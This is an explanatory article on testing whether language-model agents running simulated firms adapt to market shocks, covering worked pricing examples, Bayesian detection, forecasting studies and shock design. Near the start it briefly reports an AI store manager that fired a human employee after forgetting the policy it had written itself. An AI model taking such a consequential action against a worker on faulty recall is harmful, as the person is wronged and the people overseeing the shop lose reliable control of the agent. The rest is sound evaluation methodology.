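# Testing whether language-model agents adapt to sudden market shocks

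## What is a market-shock test of a language-model agent?

A market-shock test is an experiment in which a language model runs a simulated firm and the market changes partway through, usually without announcement. Demand may drop, costs may rise, customers may want something else, or a competitor may make a move. The experimenters then look at whether and how soon the model changes what the firm does, and whether the changes suit the new market. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text. On its own, it answers a question and stops. To run a firm, it has to act repeatedly and see the result of each action, and a model that works this way is called an agent.

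Some agents already run real shops. In April 2026 Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, put an agent based on Google's Gemini in charge of a café in Stockholm, with a budget of $21,000. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by mid-May the café had made $5,700 in sales and spent over $16,000. On some days the agent ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes a San Francisco shop whose AI manager fired an employee for lateness after forgetting the policy it had written.

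These stories are poor evidence about adaptation. Nobody knows how many people would have bought a sandwich in Stockholm on a given Tuesday, so nobody can say whether the agent misread demand or lost track of its orders. (Andon Labs suspects forgetting, at least for the thousands of surplus gloves and napkins.) In a simulation, the experimenter writes the market and can therefore work out the best decision for every month and replay the same months without the shock, but simulations are less realistic. *Business Arena* (2026) presents this as the central tension of business simulations, since real markets have hidden state and no single correct course of action, while simplified ones are easier to score but lose much of what makes business difficult.

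### Agents, harnesses, runs and seeds

A model can't set a price on its own. It needs a harness, the software that turns the firm's figures into text, supplies the instructions and any tools, keeps the history, and passes the model's answer back to the simulation. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.

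The harness matters a lot in shock tests because it determines what the agent can remember. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a pricing experiment from October, each model's only memory is a table of the last 20 periods and two notes, of at most 40 words each, that it wrote to itself the period before. An agent in a slump would know about a similar one 30 periods ago only if it had kept copying the fact from note to note. A failure to recognise the slump might then be due more to the harness than to the model.

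A run is one complete play of the simulation by one agent. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (March 2026), a run simulates a consumer lending company over 132 monthly steps. Two runs can differ because a model does not always give the same answer to the same text, and because the simulation includes chance events, such as a few more customers turning up in a given month.

Experimenters can repeat a simulation's chance events by reusing its seed, the number from which the simulation generates them. *CEO Arena* (2026), a September test of eight models in one shared harness, ran each of nine line-ups of competing companies for 500 days under the seeds 11, 29 and 47. The lending-company test drew its random noise independently for each trial, so a difference between two runs could partly be due to luck. Even with a fixed seed, the model's own behavior can vary between runs, so one run per seed is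 still weak evidence.

### One decision period

In a simple example, the agent runs a firm with one product. At the start of each month, the harness sends the agent a message with last month's sales, the cash in the bank and the stock on hand. The agent may call a tool, for instance to look up older figures. It then replies with a price and a production quantity, in a fixed format that the software can read. The simulator works out how many customers buy at that price, adds the revenue, subtracts the costs and updates cash and stock. The results go into the next month's message.

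Larger simulations follow the same loop with more numbers. In the benchmark *ERPBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, September 2026), agents run a cereal manufacturer with 12 products and three sales channels for six rounds of 30 simulated days. Before each decision, the agent can query tools about finance, inventory, market prices and demand. The simulator then checks the agent's orders and repairs or trims any that the firm cannot carry out. Because the firm's actions can differ from the agent's orders, a tester who wants to judge the agent needs a record of both.

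The agent commits to a price and a quantity before it knows the month's demand. It also never sees the demand curve, the rule that links price to sales. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, for example, the agents know their costs and the permitted range of prices but are never shown the demand curve. When an unannounced shock hits, the agent therefore sees only that sales were lower than expected.

### A worked market

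Suppose that monthly demand is 100 minus the price. At a price of 60, the firm can sell 40 units. Each unit costs 20 to make, and unsold units perish at the end of the month, like the café's bread. If the firm makes exactly as many units as it can sell, its profit is

(price − 20) × (100 − price).

Profit is zero at a price of 20, where the firm earns nothing per unit, and at 100, where nobody buys. It peaks halfway between, at 60. The best decision is therefore to charge 60 and produce 40 units, for a profit of 40 × 40 = 1,600.

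Now demand falls to 70 minus the price. The same reasoning puts the peak halfway between 20 and 70, at 45. The best production is 25 units and the best profit is 25 × 25 = 625. Here is what the firm earns per month in the new market under four responses:

| Response | Price | Units made | Units sold | Revenue | Cost | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change nothing | 60 | 40 | 10 | 600 | 800 | −200 |
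| Change only the price | 45 | 40 | 25 | 1,125 | 800 | 325 |
| Cut only production | 60 | 10 | 10 | 600 | 200 | 400 |
| Change both | 45 | 25 | 25 | 1,125 | 500 | 625 |

The firm has to change its price and production together. If it changes only its price, it sells to the 25 people who will pay 45 but throws away 15 units a month, which cost it 300. If it changes only its production, it wastes nothing but sells to only 10 of those 25 people. The best price also depends on the quantity produced. A firm stuck with 40 units would do better to lower its price to 35, sell 35 units and earn 425. Zhang and colleagues built their benchmark around the same dependence, since a firm earns from the demand its price attracts only if it has the goods in stock.

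The table also shows that profit falls from 1,600 to 625 even for a perfect agent. The shock itself causes this 61% drop, so the drop isn't evidence that the agent failed to adapt. It is better to compare the agent with an oracle, a hypothetical decision-maker who knows the hidden state of the market. The oracle's profit minus the agent's profit is the agent's regret. In the new market, an agent that changes nothing has a regret of 825 a month, and one that changes both numbers correctly has none.

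Without a warning, an agent can't know about the shock in its first month, so a sensible one charges 60, makes 40 units and loses 200. It then learns only that 10 units sold at a price of 60. That fits the true new demand, but it fits equally well a market in which three out of four customers have left and the rest will pay what they always paid. In that market, demand would be (100 − price)/4, the best price would still be 60, and cutting production to 10 units would be right. So the agent in the third row of the table may have made a reasonable first guess. If it keeps making 10 units and selling out, it will never learn that the guess was wrong. To tell the two markets apart, it has to try another price with some extra units on hand. At 45, the true market would buy 25 units and the imagined one about 14.

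### Adaptation and what resembles it

Here, an agent adapts to a shock if the shock causes it to change its decisions and the change moves them towards what is now best. For example, an agent adapts if it sees 10 sales in March and moves towards a price of 45 and 25 units in April, but stays at a price of 60 and 40 units in an otherwise identical run without the shock, called a no-shock control.

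Persistence means keeping the earlier strategy, whether or not that is wise. If sales normally vary by a few units from month to month, and an agent sells 36 units instead of 40 and changes nothing, its persistence is justified. Perseveration is persistence after the agent has had enough evidence to justify a change, as when it still charges 60 and makes 40 units after four months of selling 10 and throwing away 30. Overreaction is the opposite mistake. An agent overreacts if it responds to the harmless month with 36 sales by halving production to 20 units, which halves its profit to 800.

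An agent can also do well by luck. Suppose it had planned since January to try a price of 45 and a production of 25 in March, and the shock happens to arrive in March. It earns the full 625 from the first month on and seems to have adapted well. In the no-shock control, the same move would have cut its profit from 1,600 to 625.

Profit in the shocked run cannot show whether an agent adapted or was lucky. The agent's decisions alone cannot distinguish justified persistence from perseveration, because the behavior is the same and only the evidence available to the agent differs. A test therefore needs a record of what the agent had seen by each month and a comparison without the shock. Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026) get this comparison in *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* by leaving half of their simulated customers unchanged.

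### Management games and card sorting

Simulated firms are much older than language models. Faria and Schumacher (1984), in *The Use of Decision Simulations in Management Training Programs*, trace them to war games, through a 1955 exercise in which players managed the US Air Force's inventory. The first widely known business game followed in 1956, for the American Management Association. Five teams of executives ran competing firms in a one-product industry. Every quarter they decided on price, production volume, research and marketing, and a computer returned reports on sales, revenues, costs and profits. Replacing the executives with a language model gives the loop described above. Recent simulations such as Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a vending-machine business, are the same kind of game.

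The early games could also include shocks. Acer (1960) explains in *Business Games* that the umpire could change the constants in the equations during play, to imitate a cycle of inflation and deflation or to alter how strongly customers responded to prices. Acer also observes that most games penalised inconsistency, and that built-in delays weakened the effects of sudden changes of policy. These features make sense in a course meant to teach managers to plan, but they are a problem for a test of adaptation, because a simulation built this way can reward an agent for not changing its strategy.

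Psychologists have also studied adaptation to change, using tasks in which sticking with the old behaviour is the error. The best known is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which goes back to Grant and Berg's *A behavioral analysis of degree of reinforcement and ease of shifting* (1948). Participants sort cards whose symbols differ in colour, shape and number. They aren't told the sorting rule, only whether each choice is correct. After a streak of correct answers, the rule changes without notice, say from colour to shape. Continuing to sort by colour is then a perseverative error, while mistakes unrelated to the old rule are called non-perseverative.

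Reversal learning is simpler still. Only one of two options brings a reward, and once the subject has learned which, the experimenter swaps them. *The rat's not for turning* (Nilsson, Alsiö and colleagues, 2015), a review of this research, distinguishes two obstacles to switching. One is the pull of the previously rewarded option. The other, "learned non-reward", is a reluctance to try the option that previously brought no reward. Both could hinder an agent in the worked market. Before the shock, a price of 45 earned at most 1,375, so an agent that had tried it would have learned to avoid it. After the shock, the agent has to stop relying on 60 and become willing to try 45 again. The review also notes that habits allow fast, efficient responses and free up attention, so repetition isn't a fault in itself.

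Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, gave a 64-round version of the card test to 120 people and to five language models that newer ones have since replaced: GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The rule changed after eight correct answers in a row. All the models except DeepSeek-R1 beat the human participants. Those four models mostly made perseverative errors, while the people mostly made non-perseverative ones.

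Good scores on the card test don't show that an agent would do well in markets. In the card test, a single "incorrect" is reliable evidence, so the best strategy is to keep the rule after a success and switch after a failure. An agent that ran a firm this way would overreact to every slow month. Scoring is contentious even with such clear feedback. *An improved diagrammatic procedure*, a 2024 guide to the card test, describes the scoring of perseveration as complicated and notes a lack of consensus on terms and methods.

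*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) applies the idea in conditions closer to those agents work in. The agent has three groups of tools that do the same job, and the group that works changes silently during the session, except in a control branch. Ye tested four models with 16 runs each. After a change to a group that had never worked before, GPT-5.5 completed 87% of its turns, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 66%, MiMo-V2.5 60% and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 39%. But GPT-5.5 mostly managed this by calling the working tools alongside the broken ones, without ever settling on the group that worked. A firm with one product can't hedge this way, because it has to post one price and pay for one production quantity before it learns whether the market has changed.

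## When should a firm change course, and do models judge it well?

In the example market, demand followed the price exactly, so a drop from 40 sales to 10 could only mean that the market had changed. Most simulations add random variation, so an agent that sees a bad month has to judge whether a shock or bad luck caused it. Bayes' rule is the standard for that judgement because it specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a probability.

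### When waiting is rational

Suppose monthly demand at a price of 60 averages 40 units with a standard deviation of 10, so demand falls between 30 and 50 in about two months out of three. The firm counts the customers it turns away, so it knows demand even when it sells out. A shock would lower the average to 30 and leave the standard deviation unchanged. The agent puts the chance that this has happened at 5%, and then sees that the latest month's demand was 30.

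If demand follows a bell curve, a month at 30 is about 1.65 times as likely after the shock as without it. This ratio is e^0.5, where 0.5 is the squared distance from the old average (10²) divided by twice the squared standard deviation (2 × 10²). Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a shock by this ratio, so odds of 5 to 95 become 8.2 to 95, a probability of about 8%.

Five such months multiply the odds by about 12, which raises the probability to 39%, and it passes 50% only in the sixth month. Real demand after a shock would also scatter around 30 rather than equal 30 every month. In about one case in eight, the first five months together would still look more like the old market than the new one.

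A larger shock is much easier to detect. If average demand fell from 40 to 10, as in the worked market, and variation stayed the same, a single month at 10 would raise the probability of a shock from 5% to 83%. Going four months without changing course would be perseveration in that market but sensible in the market with the smaller shock.

Even when a shock is more likely than not, a change of course may not be justified, because changing wrongly and failing to change can have different costs. Suppose the milder shock has turned demand into 90 minus the price. The best response is to charge 55 and produce 35 units, for a monthly profit of 1,225. An agent that keeps its price at 60 and its output at 40 earns 1,000, so switching gains 225 a month. But if there was no shock, the same switch cuts profit from 1,600 to 1,225, a loss of 375. (These figures treat average demand as certain.) Switching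 therefore raises average profit only if the probability of the shock exceeds 375/(375 + 225), or 62.5%, and it takes seven months of sales at 30 units to reach that level.

An agent could also make a smaller change. After five months, the best small adjustment is to a price of about 58 and a quantity of 42 units, which would add about 4 a month to an expected profit of nearly 1,400. So the agent loses almost nothing by waiting for more evidence. If it waits for years, something else must explain the delay, such as escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more into a plan because of what one has already put into it.

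Switching can also be expensive, because a firm may have to retool a production line or break a contract with a supplier. If switching costs 900 and gains 225 a month, the firm needs four months to recover the cost, even if the agent is certain of the shock. If demand recovers after two months, an agent that switched at once has spent 900 to gain 450 and must pay again to switch back.

A less obvious reason to persist is that the market may change too often for new knowledge to stay useful. Posen and Levinthal (2012), in *Chasing a Moving Target*, modelled an organisation that repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain payoffs. It can explore, by trying options to learn about them, or exploit, by using the option that looks best so far. Turbulence makes old knowledge stale, which is the usual argument for more exploration, but Posen and Levinthal pointed out that it makes new knowledge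 go stale too. If the market is likely to change again before an experiment has repaid its cost, the firm can do better by using what it already knows. This holds only under some conditions, but it means that the agent that experiments most won't necessarily do best in a volatile simulation.

### How much weight to give the latest surprise

The detection example has one possible shock, of known size. In many markets the level of demand moves again and again, by amounts that nobody knows in advance. An agent then needs a rule for revising its forecast every month. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011), in *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, studied how people do this in a market with two kinds of random change:

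demand this month = current level + temporary noise

current level = last month's level + permanent shift

Demand is affected by noise with standard deviation n, which lasts one month, and by a shift with standard deviation c, which is permanent. The forecaster sees only demand, so when a month comes in 20 units above the forecast, the forecaster cannot tell how much of the 20 will last.

A simple rule is to move the forecast by a fixed fraction α of the latest error:

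new forecast = old forecast + α × (demand − old forecast)

With α = 0 the forecaster ignores the surprise, and with α = 1 the forecast is simply last month's demand. The best fraction depends only on the ratio W = c²/n², which compares lasting change with noise. Each month's figure reduces the forecaster's uncertainty about the level, and the next possible shift adds to it. Over a long run the two effects balance when α² + Wα − W = 0, and the positive solution is

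α = 2 / (1 + √(1 + 4/W)).

The weight is 0.62 at W = 1 and 0.94 at W = 16. It approaches zero as W does, because the long-run average is the best forecast in a market that never shifts.

The original experiment had six versions, which Katok, Hyndman and colleagues (2023) list in their *Replication Report for “Demand Forecasting Behavior”*. The formula gives these best weights for them:

| | c = 0 | c = 10 | c = 40 |
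| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| n = 10 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.94 |
| n = 40 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.62 |

The same 20-unit surprise should therefore move the forecast by about 19 units in the top right version, about 4 in the version with n = 40 and c = 10, and not at all in the left column. A tester who sees only the surprise and the response can't tell whether the response was right.

People don't adjust their weight enough between such markets. Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen found that forecasters overreacted to errors in relatively stable markets and underreacted in relatively unstable ones. *Detecting Regime Shifts* (Massey and Wu, 2005) had proposed an explanation called system neglect, in which people respond mainly to the signal in front of them and only secondarily to the system that produced it. Someone who always used a weight of about 0.6 would overreact where the right weight is 0 and underreact where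 it is 0.94. In their three experiments, Massey and Wu found overreaction most often in stable settings with noisy signals, and underreaction most often in unstable settings with precise ones.

### Language models as forecasters

Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, gave the forecasting task to 11 language models. They used two of the six versions, a stable one with c = 0 and an unstable one with c = 40, both with n = 10. For each model they simulated 67 managers over 50 rounds. In every round the model saw the last 30 weeks of demand and forecast the next week. The researchers then estimated the weight that each model had put on its latest error. These are some of the results, next to the weights of human participants:

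| Forecaster | Stable market | Unstable market |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best weight | 0 | 0.94 |
| People | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.08 | 0.20 |

Like people, all 11 models reacted too much in the stable market and too little in the unstable one, a pattern called system neglect. In the table, the right weight rises by 0.94 between the two markets, while the models' weights rise by 0.11 to 0.35. Most of these models show worse system neglect than people do.

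People and GPT-4 lose accuracy in different markets, though. If each forecaster simply applied its estimated weight every month (an approximation, because the estimates come from a richer statistical model), people's typical forecast error would be about 19% larger than the best achievable in the stable market and almost no larger in the unstable one. This fits Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen's finding that misjudgement harms people's forecasts more in stable settings. GPT-4's error would be about 4% larger than the best achievable in the stable market and 30% larger in the unstable one. With a weight of 0.33, GPT-4 would still have 30% of the gap left to close three months after a lasting jump in demand.

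Testing only in unstable markets would therefore make GPT-4 look slower to react than people, while testing only in stable ones would make its judgment look good. All of these models are old, and Zhang, Zhang and Zhao left out models with dedicated reasoning modes, so the weights themselves are weak evidence about current agents, but tests still need to include both kinds of market.

### Chasing noise

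A firm also has to turn its forecast into an order. The simplest version is the newsvendor problem, in which a newsvendor buys papers in the morning, before knowing the day's demand, and can't sell the leftovers the next day. If a paper costs c and sells for p, one more paper gains p − c if somebody buys it and loses c if nobody does. The best order is the quantity that has a (p − c)/p chance of covering all the demand. In the noisy version of the worked market, with a price of 60 and a cost of 20, this chance is two thirds. The firm should make about 44 units, slightly more than the average demand of 40, because it loses 40 on a missed sale but only 20 on an unsold unit.

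*Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B on this game for 15 rounds, with 10 repetitions of each condition. In the basic version, demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300, and the prompt gave the models this range. The selling price was 12. Regardless of demand in the previous round, the best order was 225 at a unit cost of 3 and 75 at a unit cost of 9.

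This makes the game a clean test for overreaction. Once an agent has found the best order, any further move towards the last round's demand is a response to noise, which researchers call demand chasing. Liu and colleagues sorted the rounds by the size of the previous error and checked which way the next order moved. When the low-margin product came first, GPT-4o moved towards the last demand in 100% of cases after the largest quarter of errors, GPT-4 in 86% and LLaMA-8B in 69%. The human players in Schweitzer and Cachon's 2000 experiment, used for comparison, moved towards demand 17% of the time and left the order alone 72% of the time. When the high-margin product came first, the figures for moving towards demand were 83% for GPT-4o, 93% for GPT-4, 75% for LLaMA-8B and 38% for people.

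An agent that picked a slightly different order at random every round would move towards the last demand about half the time, so 69% is much weaker evidence of chasing than it looks. GPT-4o's 100% is hard to explain that way. Liu and colleagues also describe a correction after a large error as the rational response, which seems wrong in this game. A large error would be informative if demand could shift, as in Kremer's market, but here the range is fixed and known, so demand of 290 in one round doesn't make 290 more likely in the next.

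The models were sometimes able to do better. In another version, Liu and colleagues supplied the formula for the best order and moved demand to between 901 and 1,200, so that even a poor order made money. GPT-4o's average order was within about 0.1% of the best one. GPT-4 stayed within about 1.3%, though it still wrote about managing risk when there was no risk of a loss. LLaMA-8B ordered 11% too little in one condition.

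### Telling real shifts from false ones

The newsvendor game can reveal only overreaction, because nothing in it changes permanently. An agent that ignored every demand figure would do very well. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) includes both stable and changing markets. Its benchmark has 1,320 inventory problems, of which 720 use artificial demand and 600 use sales records from the clothing chain H&M. Each artificial problem lasts 50 periods. In some, demand varies around a constant average. In others, the average jumps or drops without notice at period 16, by between 30% and 200%. Others have trends, seasons, changes in variability, or surges that end after ten periods.

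Besides language models, Baek and colleagues tested a conventional ordering rule. It estimates demand from all past periods with equal weight, so it has no means of noticing a shift and adapts only slowly as new figures dilute the old ones. They then combined the rule with a model in two ways. Either the model saw the rule's recommendation and made the final order, or the model supplied the forecast and the rule calculated the order. The score is the profit divided by what a firm would earn if it met all demand and never had stock left over. These are the results for Gemini 3 Flash, with 48 problems behind each number:

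| Who decides | No shift | Demand rises | Demand falls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule alone | 0.802 | 0.774 | 0.557 |
| Gemini alone | 0.653 | 0.703 | 0.567 |
| Gemini, advised by the rule | 0.771 | 0.789 | 0.611 |
| Rule, with Gemini's forecasts | 0.780 | 0.800 | 0.656 |

When demand rose, Gemini on its own did worse than a rule that can't detect shifts, and when demand fell, it did barely better. The last row shows that Gemini's forecasts beat the rule's after both kinds of shift once the ordering arithmetic was done for it, so poor detection wasn't its main weakness. Gemini was bad at keeping track of stock on order, and in half of these problems orders took four periods to arrive. Anyone judging the results by profit alone would have mistaken this for a failure to adapt.

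After a fall, GPT-5 Mini working alone beat the rule by 0.07, while Grok 4.1 Fast alone lost to it by 0.06. With no shift, all three models did worse alone than the rule.

Gemini's forecasts lowered the rule's score by 0.022 in markets without a shift and raised it by 0.099 in markets where demand fell. If those were the only two kinds of market, the forecasts would improve the average score as long as demand fell in more than about 18% of markets. A benchmark in which demand fell in every market would not show the 0.022 loss.

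Baek and colleagues describe a run that shows where that loss comes from. Demand varied around a constant average of 100 with a standard deviation of 25. After periods with 122, 121 and 145 units, Gemini recorded a "demand regime shift" in its notes and forecast 145 to 150 for the next period. Demand was then 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63. Under the detection example's calculation, with the same 5% starting probability, the chance of a lasting rise to 130 was about 29% after the three high periods. It was reasonable to raise the forecast somewhat, but not to 145. In later notes, Gemini described a stabilised regime and then a cooling of the earlier spike, neither of which had happened.

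In another run, the average did double, from 100 to 200. The first period after the shift brought 273 units, nearly seven standard deviations above the old average. Gemini noted that this could be an outlier or a new regime. After a second high period, with 170 units, it treated the shift as confirmed and planned for about 220. Its caution was sensible because 273 units, though too many to be chance variation around the old average, could have come from a temporary surge, and the benchmark includes such surges.

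A good judge of shifts should also respond to what mistakes cost. Baek and colleagues varied the value of a sale from one to 19 times the cost of holding a leftover unit. The higher the ratio, the more often a firm should end a period with stock left over. The conventional rule did so in 47% of periods at the lowest ratio and 60% at the highest. Gemini on its own went from 74% to 76%, so it kept too much stock when holding it was relatively expensive and hardly adjusted when a missed sale became the costlier mistake.

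### Warnings and false alarms

Some shocks come with warnings, though the warnings aren't always right. In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) tested how agents prepare for a disruption that may not happen. They used a version of the beer game, a standard exercise in which each company in a supply chain orders from the next. An overseas factory supplies an importer through a port, the importer supplies a wholesaler, and the wholesaler supplies a retailer. Customers want between 0 and 8 units a day, 4 on average. The same model runs all four companies, as separate agents that can't see each other's stock. Holding a unit costs 0.5 a day, and owing one to a customer costs 1.

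On day 11 the agents receive a warning that a typhoon may close the port, with a probability of 50%. On day 15 an update raises this to 70% or lowers it to 30%. On day 16 the authority announces its decision. The overall probability of closure is 50%, and a closure lasts from day 17 to day 19. The stated probabilities are correct, so the agents only have to decide how much to prepare for a 50% chance of closure, not how reliable the warnings are.

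A closure deprives the importer of about three days of supply, or 12 units, so a 50% chance of closure means an expected shortage of 6 units. Joo and colleagues tested a conventional ordering rule with different buffers over 1,000 simulated sequences of customer demand. When only the importer held extra stock, a 3-unit buffer did best, saving 6.3 per run. A 6-unit buffer, equal to the expected shortage, saved nothing, partly because the factory couldn't fill the extra orders at once. When every company in the chain added a buffer, costs rose at every size tested.

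They then ran four current models at low reasoning effort on 10 of the demand sequences. For each model and sequence, they compared runs with the warnings to runs without them. "Extra orders" in the table are relative to the full-buffer rule, after an update that made the storm more likely to hit.

| Model | Extra orders | Rise in cost from the warnings | Share of the rise when the port stayed open |
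| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.89 times | 17.0 | 83% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.84 times | 26.3 | 90% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.34 times | 61.9 | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.36 times | 169.4 | 44% |

Three of the four models overreacted, and Terra ordered about as much as the full buffer calls for. In normal weather, the chains cost between 618 and 1,051 per run. The warnings raised costs for the Opus and Sonnet chains on all 10 demand sequences. For Terra and Sol, the rise was small enough to be chance, since their costs went up on only 5 and 7 of the 10. The last column divides up this rise, so their 83% and 90% are much less reliable than the percentages for the two Claude models.

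False alarms, in which the port stayed open, thus caused between 44% and 90% of the loss. But no model's chain gained on average even when the port did close. Extra stock helps only if the right company holds it at the right time. The retailers and wholesalers run by Sol, Opus and Sonnet also stocked up, although the port doesn't supply them directly. The Sonnet agents also kept ordering during the closure, when nothing could get through. Sonnet's wholesaler drew so much stock out of the importer that the importer's backlog tripled. This shortage caused most of Sonnet's loss in the runs where the port closed, so the size of its early reaction doesn't explain that loss.

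The agents were also slow to cut back. When the update lowered the probability to 30%, the rule with the full buffer ordered 1.9 units less than normal that day to reduce its stock. Terra's chain ordered about the normal amount, while Sol's ordered 0.6 units more than normal, Opus's 1.6 more and Sonnet's 5.4 more. An agent can therefore overreact to a signal and keep overreacting after the evidence weakens.

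It is unclear how far this carries over to other shocks, because the test used only one typhoon, one prompt wording and a low reasoning setting. Joo and colleagues also point to an earlier study in which models had to give a single alert level for a port and often set it too low. They suggest that repeated ordering explains the difference, because every day under a warning is another chance to add a little more. If they are right, the same model could underreact in a questionnaire and overreact in a simulation.

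### What a test of change alone would reward

An agent in the noisy worked market could follow a crude rule: after any month with demand of 30 or less, switch to a price of 55 and 35 units for the next month. In a test where every run contains the shock that takes average demand to 30, this agent would look alert because it would often change in the right direction within a month or two, long before the evidence could justify it.

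In a market without the shock, about one month in six is that bad by chance. The agent would switch needlessly at least once in 87% of calm years and lose about 375 each time. A test made up only of shocks would not count these losses, so it would reward overreaction and rank this agent above one that waited for the seventh month. To penalise overreaction, the tester has to include ordinary bad months, brief dips and false warnings, and count what the agent loses in them. If Joo and colleagues had simulated only the storms that closed the port, they would have missed about half of the damage to the Opus and Sonnet chains.

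## How should the shock be designed?

Calm runs and false alarms penalise agents that overreact, but an agent can still score well by responding to every real shock in the same crude way. To catch this, a tester has to vary the shocks so that no single response is always right.

### Four cases with different right answers

In the worked market, when demand falls from 100 minus the price to 70 minus the price, the firm should cut its price from 60 to 45. Suppose instead that demand stays at 100 minus the price and the cost of making a unit rises from 20 to 40. Profit again falls, from 1,600 to 800 if the firm changes nothing. But profit is now (price − 40) × (100 − price), which peaks halfway between 40 and 100, so the firm should raise its price to 70 and make 30 units, for a profit of 900.

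An agent that lowers its price whenever profit falls would pass the first test and fail the second. The table adds a rise in demand and a month in which only 30 customers turn up by chance. The last column is for this agent, a "price-cutter" that responds to any fall in profit by charging 45 and making 25 units from then on.

| Case | Profit in the first month | Best price afterwards | Best output | Best monthly profit | Price-cutter's monthly profit |
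| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand falls to 70 − price | −200 | 45 | 25 | 625 | 625 |
| Unit cost rises to 40 | 800 | 70 | 30 | 900 | 125 |
| Demand rises to 120 − price | 1,600 | 70 | 50 | 2,500 | 1,600 |
| One unlucky month | 1,000 | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 625 |

The price-cutter is perfect in the first case, but it averages 744 a month over all four, while an agent that never changes anything averages 950. The tester has to record output as well as price, because the best price is 70 after either the cost rise or the demand rise, but the best output is lower after the cost rise and higher after the demand rise.

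Different kinds of shock also test different abilities. After a cost rise, the agent can read the new cost in its accounts, and sales at the old price haven't changed, so it only has to work out the new best decision. After a fall in demand, it first has to infer the new demand curve from its sales. An agent that handles cost rises well but not falls in demand is therefore more likely to have trouble with inference than with arithmetic.

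A supply shock limits how much the firm can make. If the factory can produce only 20 units, the best price is 80, for a profit of 1,200. A preference shock changes what customers want without changing how much they would spend. In the test by Ahmed and colleagues, for example, some customers swap the values they place on two product features. An agent then has to change its product, which the one-product firm in the worked market can't do.

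### Size and duration

Ignoring some shocks costs a firm much more than ignoring others. If unit cost rises by d (up to 40), a firm that keeps its price at 60 and its output at 40 earns d²/4 less than the maximum profit. If demand instead falls by d units at every price, the firm earns 20d + d²/4 less, because it also throws away d unsold units that cost 20 each. Ignoring the cost rise in the table loses 100 a month, while ignoring the fall in demand loses 825.

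So a tester looking only at profit might barely notice that an agent had ignored a doubling of its costs. The tester can judge the agent's price and output directly, or make the shock larger. A cost rise of 40 instead of 20 would quadruple the loss from ignoring it, to 400.

A single large shock tests only whether the agent responds to a fairly obvious change. By using shocks of several sizes, a tester can also find the smallest one that gets a response and check whether the response grows with the shock. Ahmed and colleagues used a single large shock, and they list repeated shocks and smooth drift among what they did not test.

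Unlike a permanent shock, a temporary one also tests whether the agent changes back at the right time. Suppose demand falls to 70 minus the price for two months and then recovers. An agent that switches to a price of 45 and 25 units in the second month earns 825 more that month than one that changes nothing. In the third month, demand has recovered but the agent is still charging 45 and making 25 units, so it earns 975 less than the one that changed nothing. If it sees only its sales, it may not notice the recovery, because it sells all 25 units either way.

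A single run can also include several shocks. In the simulated market of *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), the true value of an asset jumps from 100 to 120 at round 33 and drops to 90 at round 66. Shocks in opposite directions expose an agent that has only learned to raise its estimates. But the second shock isn't the same size for every agent. An agent that adjusted fully to 120 has to lower its estimate by 30, while one that ignored the first shock and still assumes 100 is only 10 away from the new value. Comparing their errors right after round 66 would therefore favor the agent that ignored the first shock.

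Market cycles test whether an agent recognises a market it has seen before. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) simulates a labour market over 100 rounds and includes one experiment with a shift in demand and another with recession cycles.

### Timing and warning

A tester can measure how long an agent takes to respond to a sudden shock, but a gradual change has no single date to count from. If demand in the worked example fell by one unit a month for 30 months, the best price would fall by 0.50 a month. No single month would look unusual if demand normally varies by 10 units. An agent that keeps making small adjustments could follow the drift without noticing it. Gradual change is therefore a good test of tracking but a poor test of whether an agent can recognise that its strategy has stopped working.

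The date of the shock should vary between runs. If the shock always comes in month 31, a model that has seen a description of the test could change its price that month without any evidence from the market. With many customers or products, the tester can also stagger the dates, as Ahmed and colleagues do with their preference swaps. This makes the change harder to detect, because 12 customers who change together are much easier to notice than one.

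Whether to announce the shock depends on what the tester wants to isolate. If the agent is told that demand has fallen by 30 units at every price, it only has to do the arithmetic. If the shock is silent, the agent also has to notice it and work out what it is. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) sets a strict standard for silence in tests of agents that use software tools. The researchers alter database records halfway through a series of tasks. The agent starts each task with only its instructions and the documentation for its tools, and gets no list of changes, version number, timestamp or alert. In a market test, a new line in the monthly report could reveal the shock just as an alert would.

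Running both versions lets a tester separate the two difficulties. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, testing seven models on command-line tasks whose software environment had changed. On one set of 140 tasks, the silent changes cut the average success rate from 84% to 53%. Telling the agents exactly what had changed recovered 72% of the loss on average, and between 59% and 82% for individual models. So most of the loss came from having to discover the change during the task, but over a quarter remained even when the agents knew what had changed.

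### How long the agent learns first

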